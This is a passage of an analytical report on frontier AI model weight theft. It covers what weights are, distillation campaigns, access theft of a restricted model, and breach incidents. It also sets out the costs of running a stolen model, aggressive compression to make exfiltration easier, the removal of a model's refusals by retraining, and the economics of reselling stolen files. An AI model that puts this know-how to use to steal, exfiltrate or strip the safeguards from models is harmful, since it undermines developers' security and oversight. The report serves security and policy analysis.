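# What happens to stolen frontier AI model weights after a breach: resale, reuse and repeat attacks

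## Model weights and the record of their loss

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the code to run them, make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. When a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic finishes training a model, it has a very large file of these numbers. Anyone with a complete copy and suitable computers can run the model without the company's help or knowledge. After a theft, the developer still has its model, but the thief has a copy too, and changing passwords does not affect that copy. The thief might use it, sell it or publish it, and might return to steal the next model. It is hard to say which of these happens in practice because hardly anyone has publicly confirmed such a theft.

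### What is in the file

A large language model, the kind of AI that writes text and computer code, is a neural network: a long chain of calculations arranged in layers. In its simplest form a layer takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of further learned numbers *b* (the "biases") and applies a fixed function *f*:

*y = f(Wx + b)*

The result *y* goes into the next layer. At the start of training, *W* holds random values and the network produces gibberish. The training software feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the developer stops training, after which the numbers stay fixed. People in the field use "weights" loosely for both *W* and *b*, as did RAND (2024), an American research organisation, in a study of how to protect them. RAND estimated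 that the weights of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability available when they are made) take up terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes.

Most of what a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cited estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year). The reported cost was $78 million, compared with nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

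A rival that trains an equivalent model itself has to assemble the chips, data and training methods. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the layout of its layers), which the thief might work out from the structure of the file. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would have paid for almost 16 trillion tokens.

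The weights are also the part of a model that a developer has some chance of securing. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from public web pages or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive access to it. The weights are bulky, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. RAND focused on the weights for these reasons.

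### Open and closed weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for download. These open-weight models include Meta's Llama 4 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper you take home and a closed-weight model to a helper whose company controls your dealings with it. Some arrangements fall in between. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5, or train it further for their own purposes, without giving them the weights. BigScience, a research project, published the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM but attached licence restrictions.

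This distinction matters for theft because it affects who controls the model. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, ban accounts and fix a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this after the model is published. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and although download sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take it down, people who already have it keep it. A stolen closed model would be in much the same position, except that nobody could identify its holder. Bengio and colleagues add that such a holder would lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons that companies have for deploying a model carefully. Closed models are also more capable on average, which makes them more attractive to steal.

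### What people call model theft

Journalists and officials use "model theft" for several kinds of events. Weight theft is the copying of closed weights without permission, by an intruder or an insider. A leak occurs when weights or code become public against the owner's wishes, whether or not anyone broke in. Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, so that it imitates the other model without copying its weights. Access theft is using a model through stolen accounts or servers without holding the weights.

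Weight theft is easily confused with other kinds of incident. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, uses the word "theft" for distillation. It also covers a packaging error through which Anthropic accidentally exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither incident involved copying Claude's weights.

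Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In testimony to the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described academic distillation of commercial models as largely accepted, so long as the researchers are not building a competitor. The dispute is over competitors who distil a developer's models against its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

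Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Outsiders cannot inspect those logs, and Anthropic is an interested party, since it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA backed Anthropic's accusation in a joint advisory. According to Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*, the agencies accused six firms, including the three Anthropic had named, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Gizmodo also linked the timing to US–China talks on AI security that were about to begin.

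Even if all of this is true, the distillers have an imitation that they had to train themselves, and they need continued access to the original to keep up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly said in a memo covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that capabilities built through distillation may not last as developers get better at detecting and blocking it. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself from the day of the theft, and the developer can't take it away by changing its service.

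Stealing access to a model gives the thief even less. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord group got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

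The group could send requests to Mythos, but nothing in the account suggests that they obtained its weights, so the headline word "leaked" is wrong. Anthropic could cut off their access by closing the route they used. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who do the same thing for money, running up charges on other companies' accounts and reselling the access.

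### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, though they noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, and cited models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both can be true because a model can leak without anyone breaking in to steal it.

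The 2022 breach of NovelAI is harder to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues' sentence about theft. Intruders took the weights of the company's image-generating model, and copies soon circulated in public. This looks like a well-known case of weight theft, and the most likely reason they did not count it is scope. Their review covers only general-purpose AI, which they define as models that can do a wide variety of tasks, and risks arising at the frontier. An image generator from a small company falls outside that scope, or at best on its edge. But the sentence about theft does not include that limit, and a reader who applies it to all AI models will be misled. It supports only the narrower claim that, by the end of 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier general-purpose model's weights.

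The closest case since then is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials, and at first it reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders got in again, this time through an outside cloud provider, and ran their own workloads on the company's development machines. In November Fireworks widened its disclosure. According to *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), the new list of affected data included some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

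Press accounts disagree about which intrusion reached the model files. The Russian business outlet Инк lists them among the losses of 24 October, while UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, links "partially created" models to the earlier intrusion. None of these accounts names a frontier model among the files or describes a complete set of weights leaving the company. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, Fireworks believes the intruders wanted money and may have meant to resell access to models, so they may not have wanted weights at all. The incident is an admitted exposure of some customers' weights, and perhaps a theft of them, but it does not contradict the narrower reading of Bengio and colleagues' finding.

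Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading open-weight models, was also breached, in July 2026, by an autonomous system of AI agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written during the investigation, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models.

As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's complete weights. One could still have happened, because a theft is publicly confirmed only if the developer or someone else notices it and is willing to talk about it.

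### Who might want them

RAND's study is still the usual starting point on attackers, although its prices and examples date from 2024. Its researchers sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" that rise with money and skill, and described these as thresholds on a continuum. Bengio and colleagues give the range as amateur hackers to nation-states, and also mention cybercrime syndicates and insiders. RAND insisted on including high-priority state operations, which discussions of commercial security often leave out.

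RAND then estimated how feasible each route to the weights would be for each category. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion about thefts that nobody had observed. The researchers interviewed 32 people for the study, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

The motives for theft follow from what the weights are worth. A competitor saves the cost of training. A government may gain more than money. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. Someone who wants help with an attack can use the stolen model unmonitored and remove its refusals with further training. Insiders can steal for any of these buyers. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, though trade secrets are a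 much wider category than weights.

Defences are uneven. Some developers have committed to withstanding criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to hold off the best-resourced attackers. They expect some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years. The attackers most likely to succeed are therefore also the most practised at staying hidden.

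Anyone studying what happens after model weights are stolen has to reason from similar cases. Leaked models are the closest, because the weights themselves got out and outsiders could see what people did with them. But leaks are public, and a rival company or intelligence service that had a frontier model to itself would have good reason to keep quiet about it. There are many more cases of stolen source code, data and hacking tools, some with known buyers and prices. But most of these goods need no special hardware, while a terabyte-sized model does, so a trade in passwords is poor evidence for a trade in weights. Economics and criminology offer theories about goods that cost nothing to copy and about repeat burglaries, but these mostly assume that the thief wants money, which a state may not. Successful secret thefts are also missing from the public record, which includes only cases that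 somebody detected or that the thief chose to reveal.

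## What a thief can do with the file, and for how long

To run a stolen model, a thief needs more than the weights file. RAND listed computing power and the architecture, but in practice the thief also needs the tokenizer, the serving code and people who can get all this working. The tokenizer is a table that turns text into numbered tokens and the model's numbered output back into text. The serving code spreads the weights over many chips and carries out the calculations in the right order. Developers of open-weight models release most of this, but users have to find their own skilled people, so open models are a good way to see how much work is involved.

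### Architecture, code and staff

A weights file contains the tables of numbers, but it may not record what the code does with them. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has a fairly complicated design. According to the developer's description, *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers, of which 69 use one method of relating the words of a text to each other and 24 use another. Every layer but one contains 896 small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token. The fixed function (the *f* in the formula for a layer) is called SiTU-GLU.

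In an online forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, several people discussed how far the file alone would get a thief. One said that it would at least list every table with its dimensions, probably under a helpful name, and that a thief could find a standard function *f* by trying the usual ones and comparing results. Another guessed that the reconstruction could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas had gone into the model. That range is too wide to be much use, but the same person cited Google's open model Gemma, which took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even though programmers had a paper describing it and a (faulty) implementation to start from.

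The same respondent thought the question unrealistic, because a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach the code too. Banerjee makes the same assumption in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on the motives for theft. The assumption seems right for an intruder who spends weeks inside a developer's network, or for an employee. It is less clearly right for someone who comes across a copy of the weights at an outside cloud provider.

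People who have a model's design can get it running very quickly. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) came out on the same day as the weights, along with free software that could run them. The vLLM team had shown a preview the week before. Umans reported in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it ran the model on the first day without any special arrangement with Moonshot, and credited vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. Hyperstack, which rents out graphics processors, had the model working eleven minutes after starting the software, on chips that the official instructions didn't list.

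The eleven minutes came after a lot of work by other people. In *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*, Baseten called adding a model to this kind of software "non-trivial", even though its business is running models and both software teams helped it. A thief with a closed model can't ask those teams for help. If the thief also took the developer's serving code, getting started might take days or weeks, mostly to adapt the code to different machines. Without that code, it could take months. Both figures are guesses, since no one has described doing this.

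### The hardware bill

The chips have to hold the whole model in memory, even though Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for any one token. The amount needed is easy to work out:

*memory = number of weights × bytes per weight*

A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least 10 H200s at 4 bits or 20 at 8 bits.

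The real requirement is higher. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, but some parts of the file use more than 4 bits, and Hyperstack measured the whole file at 1,560.94 gigabytes. That raises the minimum from 10 H200s to 12. Running the model also takes memory beyond the weights, mainly for a running record of the text so far. The instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K3* use 16 H200s, eight in each of two machines. Nvidia's instructions use 32, which leaves room for many more users at once. One machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips is also enough. Such a machine has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, according to a user's summary on Moonshot AI's download page.

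On 12 November 2026 Spheron, another rental company, advertised eight B300s at $53.92 an hour and 32 of the older H100s at $70.40. These are spot prices, which are lower because the provider can take the machines back at short notice. Running Kimi K3 on the B300s around the clock would cost about $39,000 a month, or $470,000 a year, which is less than half a per cent of the cost of training a leading model.

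Developers of closed models generally don't disclose their models' sizes, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation for Claude or GPT. Even if one of them were five times as large as K3, renting the computing power to run it would cost two to three million dollars a year. A criminal group could raise that much, and a government certainly could. Renting would leave payment details and a record of activity with a cloud company, but a thief might instead steal the computing power, as the intruders at Fireworks AI did.

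### Compressed copies

Terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed, so a thief may settle for a smaller, lower-quality copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how much quality such a copy would lose. Companies normally want to run a compressed model straight away, which limits how far they can compress it. A thief can compress it much further and then repair it with more training.

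Brown and colleagues shrank Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, about what guessing would get. Retraining alone didn't supply the knowledge, so it must have survived in the compressed file. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

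The larger Qwen2-7B lost much more. It scored 70.5% before compression, 65.5% after compression to about 3 bits per weight, and 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. But it got 50 million tokens of retraining, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from size. Brown and colleagues suspect that large models are easier to compress, and they mention a possible 160-fold reduction for Llama 3 70B. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights resembled the originals, and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do.

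All of these models are far smaller than a frontier model. Newer models may also be less compressible. Most of Kimi K3's weights already take up only 4 bits each, so going down to 1.15 bits would make the file about 3.5 times smaller, not 14, and nobody has shown that K3 would still work well afterward.

Compression helps a thief steal a model more than it helps them use it. The theft may be quicker, but the thief then waits longer for a working model because they have to rebuild it at full size and retrain it, which takes data, skilled staff and more computing. The repaired model needs as many chips as the original.

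### Whether heavy computation protects the weights

Running K3 on one machine is cheap, but one machine can't do very much. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by having them do more computation for each answer, writing long chains of reasoning before they reply. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord argued that this trend would make it less important to secure the weights of closed models. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) By October 2025, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord had softened this to "somewhat" less important.

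He supposes that training computation stays at about the level of GPT-5 while the computation for each answer grows a hundredfold. Someone who stole the weights would then avoid the cost of training but pay the same running costs as the developer, which would be most of the total. The same number of chips would also run only a hundredth as many copies of the model, so a thief with few chips would get very little work out of it.

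*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, similarly concluded that a terrorist group would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model. It also concluded that if a state stole a model, the country with more chips and electricity could still have the advantage.

Ord makes an exception for thieves who need only a few tasks done well, such as those seeking information on chemical or biological weapons. Heavier computation may even help them, because it brings more models up to the standard they need. Recent prices suggest that this exception is broad.

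The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The estimate was $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, which may differ from the actual cost of the computing. The models didn't finish every attack, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

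Results on real software are similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. At Spheron's price, $1,000 pays for about 18 hours on eight B300s. Criminals who want software exploits, rather than a business with millions of users, could afford many such attacks.

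Ord's argument is stronger for a thief who wants to sell the model to the public or run thousands of copies at once, but it still depends on training having levelled off. Moonshot calls K3 the first open model in the three-trillion class, so at least some developers are still building bigger models. The need for heavy computation also doesn't protect a developer from every state, because a country with plenty of chips but no frontier model of its own would have the most to gain from stealing one.

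### How long the advantage lasts

Weights don't degrade, so a stolen model can do the same things three years later. By then, though, anyone may be able to download a better one for free. The thief has an advantage only for as long as the stolen model is better than the free ones.

A toy model gives a feel for this. It is an illustration and rests on made-up assumptions. Say that someone steals a model on the day of its release, when it is ahead of the best free model by an amount *A*. The lead then shrinks evenly to nothing over *L* months:

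*lead after t months = A(1 − t/L)*

If the model's value to its user in any month is proportional to the lead, its total value is the area under this line, a triangle of *AL/2*. But the thief needs *D* months to get the model running, and misses the early part, when the lead is largest. What remains is a smaller triangle with a base of *L − D* months and a height of *A(1 − D/L)*. Dividing the small triangle by the large one gives

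*share of the value left = (1 − D/L)²*

With a four-month lead and a two-month delay, the thief has half the time left but only 25% of the value. Cutting the delay to one month would leave 56% of the value, which is why it matters so much whether the thief took the serving code.

The other number in the formula is the capability lag, the time until a freely available model matches a given closed one. Several groups have measured it. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at about three months. On cyber skills alone, its figure for October 2026 was six to seven months.

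AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks testing particular skills, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper end comes from the simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

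Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg give the widest range, 5 to 13 months for the lag on cyber tasks, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. The article doesn't explain how they arrived at this estimate, so it deserves less weight than the others. The table below shows what each estimate would mean in the toy model for a thief with a two-month delay.

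| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months | Share of value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 | 25% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 | 25–51% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 | 44–51% |
| Positive Technologies and ITMO | Cyber | 5–13 | 36–72% |

On these numbers, a stolen model keeps its advantage longer in hacking than in general work, and hacking is what many thieves would want it for.

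However, all of these estimates give only the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. A thief who has just stolen the best closed model needs to know how long open models will take to catch up with it, which may be longer if the stolen model was an unusually big step forward. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its lag figure doesn't predict whether open models will follow.

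In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability in June 2026, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

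The gap also depends on the task. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. On a set of very hard academic questions without tools, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable scored 53.3. Someone who wanted a model for command-line work would have little reason to steal Fable when K3 is free.

Paying for access to the closed original is an alternative to using a stolen copy, as are free models, and for most purposes it is easier than theft. But paying customers get the model with its restrictions. When Moonshot ran Claude Fable 5 on its own set of 80 coding tasks, some of them about security, Anthropic's service refused or diverted 14. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it, so for someone planning an attack, paid access is not a full substitute for the stolen copy.

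### Why an unreleased model is worth more

Developers run models internally before releasing them. If a thief steals a model three months before release and open models match it four months after release, the thief's lead over open models is seven months instead of four. With the same two-month delay, the share of value left rises from 25% to 51%.

The total value is also larger, because free models have had less time to improve and the lead starts out bigger. If the lead shrinks at a steady rate, it stands at 1.75*A* on the day of the theft, where *A* is the lead on release day. When the thief gets the model running two months later, the lead is 1.25*A* with five months to go, so the remaining triangle has an area of 3.1*A*, compared with 0.5*A* for the model stolen on release day. With the same delay, the thief therefore gets over six times as much value from a model stolen three months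 before release. During the thief's first month of use, the model isn't available even to paying customers.

The toy model is too simple in several ways. Open models improve in jumps, so a single release could end a thief's lead overnight. The lead is also shorter if the thief stole the model some time after its release. But the results of using a stolen model can outlast the lead. An intruder who uses one to steal a company's data in the first month still has the data in the twelfth. And when a task needs a certain level of skill, a small lead may be very valuable, but only if it puts the stolen model above that level.

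### Keeping, selling, extorting, publishing

A thief has four broad options: use the model quietly, sell it, demand money from the developer, or publish it. The choice depends on who the thief is.

Banerjee is sceptical that a thief could make money by selling a stolen model. He describes his post as hastily written, and it contains no data, but the reasoning is useful. He argues that a thief selling access over the internet would lack the chips and scale to match the prices of a company like OpenAI. If the model was unreleased and good value for its price, the thief might attract customers briefly, but Banerjee expects that the developer would then release its best model and win them back.

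The thief could instead sell the file to another government. Banerjee says some might pay over $100 million, but he doubts there is much to gain from such a sale. If free models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer is paying only for that lead. The buyer also learns little from the weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee thinks only countries racing to build very advanced AI would be interested. And a buyer can never be sure of having the only copy.

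I think the prospects for someone selling access are slightly worse than a price comparison alone suggests. But a criminal seller doesn't have to beat OpenAI on price if the customers want things that OpenAI refuses to provide.

Open-weight models already meet much of that demand, though. Safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests of them. The seller could charge extra only for what the stolen model does better than they do.

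A criminal group might therefore do better to use the model for its own attacks, or to threaten the developer with publication. Extortion requires no chips, serving code or specialists, only proof that the group has the file, so the delay *D* is close to zero. But demanding money would alert the developer to the theft and prompt an investigation, and paying would not remove the group's copy. The threat also weakens each month as free models catch up. There appears to be no public example of anyone trying this with a frontier model's weights, so it is hard to say whether a developer would pay.

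An activist who believes that AI should be open to everyone can simply publish the file. This needs no hardware and brings no income, and other people will work out how to run it. Banerjee is more worried about states than about such "hacktivists", who he thinks are very unlikely to be able to carry out the theft unless AI tools make attacking much easier than defending.

An insider may be able to take the code, the tokenizer and a good understanding of the system along with the weights, which shortens the delay. But few employees have 16 H200s of their own, so an insider who wants to profit probably needs a buyer or a new employer who does. The usual example is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department indicted in 2024. Prosecutors accused him of copying Google's confidential files to his personal account while he was secretly affiliated with two companies based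 in China. The indictment did not allege that he passed the files on to them, but the case suggests that an insider may have somewhere to take stolen material without going through an underground market. It is weaker evidence about weights, because knowledge of how to build AI systems can stay useful for several generations of models, while any one model's lead runs out in months.

Most of the commercial objections don't apply to a state, so the low resale value of weights is little reassurance if the likely thief is a government. A state doesn't need to sell the model, may have its own chips and engineers, and can secretly use the model for surveillance, hacking or weapons research. Banerjee expects states to keep quiet about a theft. Publishing a model stolen from an American company would cause diplomatic problems, and the developer could recognise the model if it had planted a hidden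 marker in it.

Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines a future GPT-8, used only inside OpenAI, that makes research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research just as much. In the five months the thief had left in the example above, it would do 25 months of research, a gain of 20 months. The toy model doesn't fit this case, because the thief's own models improve along the way and the benefit doesn't end when free models catch up.

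The factor of five is invented, and a stolen model would probably speed up research by less than that. Research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model, and Ord's argument applies fully to anyone who wants thousands of copies working at once. The thief would also have to trust a model that it had not trained and did not fully understand. But even a much smaller speed-up could be worth more to a government than the $100 million that Banerjee suggests another state might pay for the file.

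The thief is less certain to learn how the developer built the model. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal the architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief could ask the model about them. A reader replied under the post that developers had probably not put such secrets in the training data. If the reader is right, a state that wanted to keep up after the stolen model fell behind would have to steal the next one.

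## Why stolen copies cannot be sold exclusively or reliably deleted

A thief can try to get money for a stolen model from buyers who want the file or from the developer, who might pay to keep it away from everyone else. Both deals are hard to make because copying the file costs almost nothing and nobody can prove that no other copies exist. Economists have studied markets with these problems since the 1960s, and much of what they found applies to model weights, with some important exceptions.

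### Judging the file before paying

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. A buyer can't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. An inventor with a patent can get around this by showing the invention to the buyer and suing if the buyer uses it without paying, but a thief can't go to court.

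The paradox is weaker for model weights than for a formula, because a buyer can try a model without getting its weights but can't read a formula without learning it. A thief with enough chips to run the stolen model could let a buyer question it before paying for the weights. This would show the buyer how good the model was, but not whether the thief had the weights, because a fraudster could forward each question to the developer's paid service and pass the answers back. To guard against this, the buyer could ask for something the service doesn't offer, such as a version of the model retrained to stop refusing requests. The fraud is harder with an unreleased model, which has no public service, but anyone with stolen access, like the Discord group that got into Claude Mythos Preview, could still manage it.

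The thief could also hand over a few layers of the network as a sample, which gives little away because they are useless without the rest. But only the developer can check a sample against the original, so a fraudster could show any other buyer similar-looking layers from an open-weight model.

Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect information might estimate its value from what similar information has been worth on average. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens to a whole market when buyers do this, with used cars as his main example. The seller knows whether a car is a bad one (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average car, and owners of good cars keep them. The average quality drops, buyers offer less, and more owners leave the market.

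The same thing could happen with stolen weights. Imagine that ten people claim to have the weights of the same model and only two of them do. The real file is worth $10 million to a buyer and a fake is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most two-tenths of $10 million, or $2 million. If the real thieves want at least $3 million for the risk they are taking, they leave, and the eight remaining offers are all fakes. In general, if a share *q* of the offers are real, the real file is worth *V*, and a real thief won't sell for less than *c*, the real thieves stay only if

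*qV ≥ c*

With these invented numbers, at least three of the ten offers would have to be real.

Sellers of good products can sometimes avoid this problem by proving what they have. Lecture notes from MIT describe this "Full Disclosure Principle" as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's "Lemons Principle". When proof is easy to provide, the seller with the best product provides it, the next best seller follows, and buyers learn to assume the worst of anyone who offers no proof. A live demonstration by a thief who has the weights would work this way.

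Underground markets also have middlemen. The US Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Diogo Santos Coelho* (2022) alleges that Coelho administered RaidForums, a website where people traded hacked databases, and offered an "Official Middleman Service" there for a fee. The buyer sent him cryptocurrency and the seller sent him the files. He checked the files, confirmed that both sides were satisfied, and then released the money and the files. In April 2020 an FBI informant used the service to buy stolen data for about $4,000. The informant downloaded the data, and two days later told the middleman to release the money.

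Prosecutors allege that in an earlier deal, in March 2019, the administrator used a second name to offer an undercover officer about 1.1 million stolen payment card records. He allegedly handed over three records to win the officer's trust, then acted as both seller and middleman, took about $4,000 and never delivered the rest. These allegations have not been tried in the United States, and Red Hot Cyber's *The KING of RaidForums remains in limbo* (2025) reports that the High Court in London overturned the decision to extradite him.

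A middleman could do the same job for weights, although checking the file properly would mean renting enough chips to run it. The sums would be much larger than $4,000, so the middleman would be more tempted to keep the money. The middleman would also have a copy of the file after checking it.

### What the first sale does to the price of the second

Even a buyer who is sure the file is real must consider who else will get it. Arrow noted that without legal protection "any one purchaser can destroy" the seller's monopoly, because the purchaser can reproduce the information at little or no cost. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun worked out mathematically how much a seller can still earn in *Reselling Information* (2020).

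Ali and colleagues model one seller with a piece of information and several buyers, who each value it at the same amount *v*. People meet in pairs at random. When someone who has the information meets someone who doesn't, they trade if their combined gain is larger from trading now than from waiting. The seller gets a fixed share *w* of the gain, which is at least half. After a trade, both the seller and the buyer can sell the information to others, and neither can make a binding promise not to. Ali and colleagues study what happens to prices as the time between meetings shrinks towards zero.

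The paper's main result is that once two people have the information, its price falls towards zero. Suppose two people have the file and a third refuses to pay what one of them is asking. The buyer loses very little, because another chance to buy will come along shortly, but the seller may lose the sale for good, because the buyer could meet the other seller next. Each seller therefore lowers the price, even though the two never bid against each other directly.

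For two sellers and one remaining buyer with equal bargaining power, Ali and colleagues give a formula that simplifies to

*price = v × r / (2r + λ)*

Here *λ* is the average number of times a year that the buyer meets each seller, and *r* is the yearly discount rate for both sides. If the buyer meets each seller once a month and *r* is 10%, the price is less than 1% of what the information is worth to the buyer.

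If five buyers each value a stolen file at $10 million, again with equal bargaining power, the seller's income depends on the arrangement. The theory gives these prices when people meet very often.

| Arrangement | First buyer of the file pays | Each of the other four pays | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can resell | $5 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Everyone can resell, and the seller deals with anyone | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
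| Everyone can resell, and the seller insists on one first buyer | $5 million | Almost nothing | About $5 million |
| Everyone can resell, and the seller first collects four prepayments | $5 million | About $5 million, in advance | About $25 million |

If the seller will deal with anyone, even the first sale brings in almost nothing, because every buyer knows the second copy will be nearly free and nobody wants to buy first.

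The seller does better by choosing one buyer and refusing to sell to the others until he has bought. That buyer can't wait for someone else to go first, so he pays $5 million. The refusal is believable because the seller and any other buyer both prefer to wait. They would share a gain of $10 million if they traded early, but waiting brings them $15 million in total, because the seller gets $5 million from the chosen buyer and the other buyer soon gets a copy worth $10 million for almost nothing. The seller can do this only once, and Ali and colleagues show that without some further device he can never earn more than one buyer's share.

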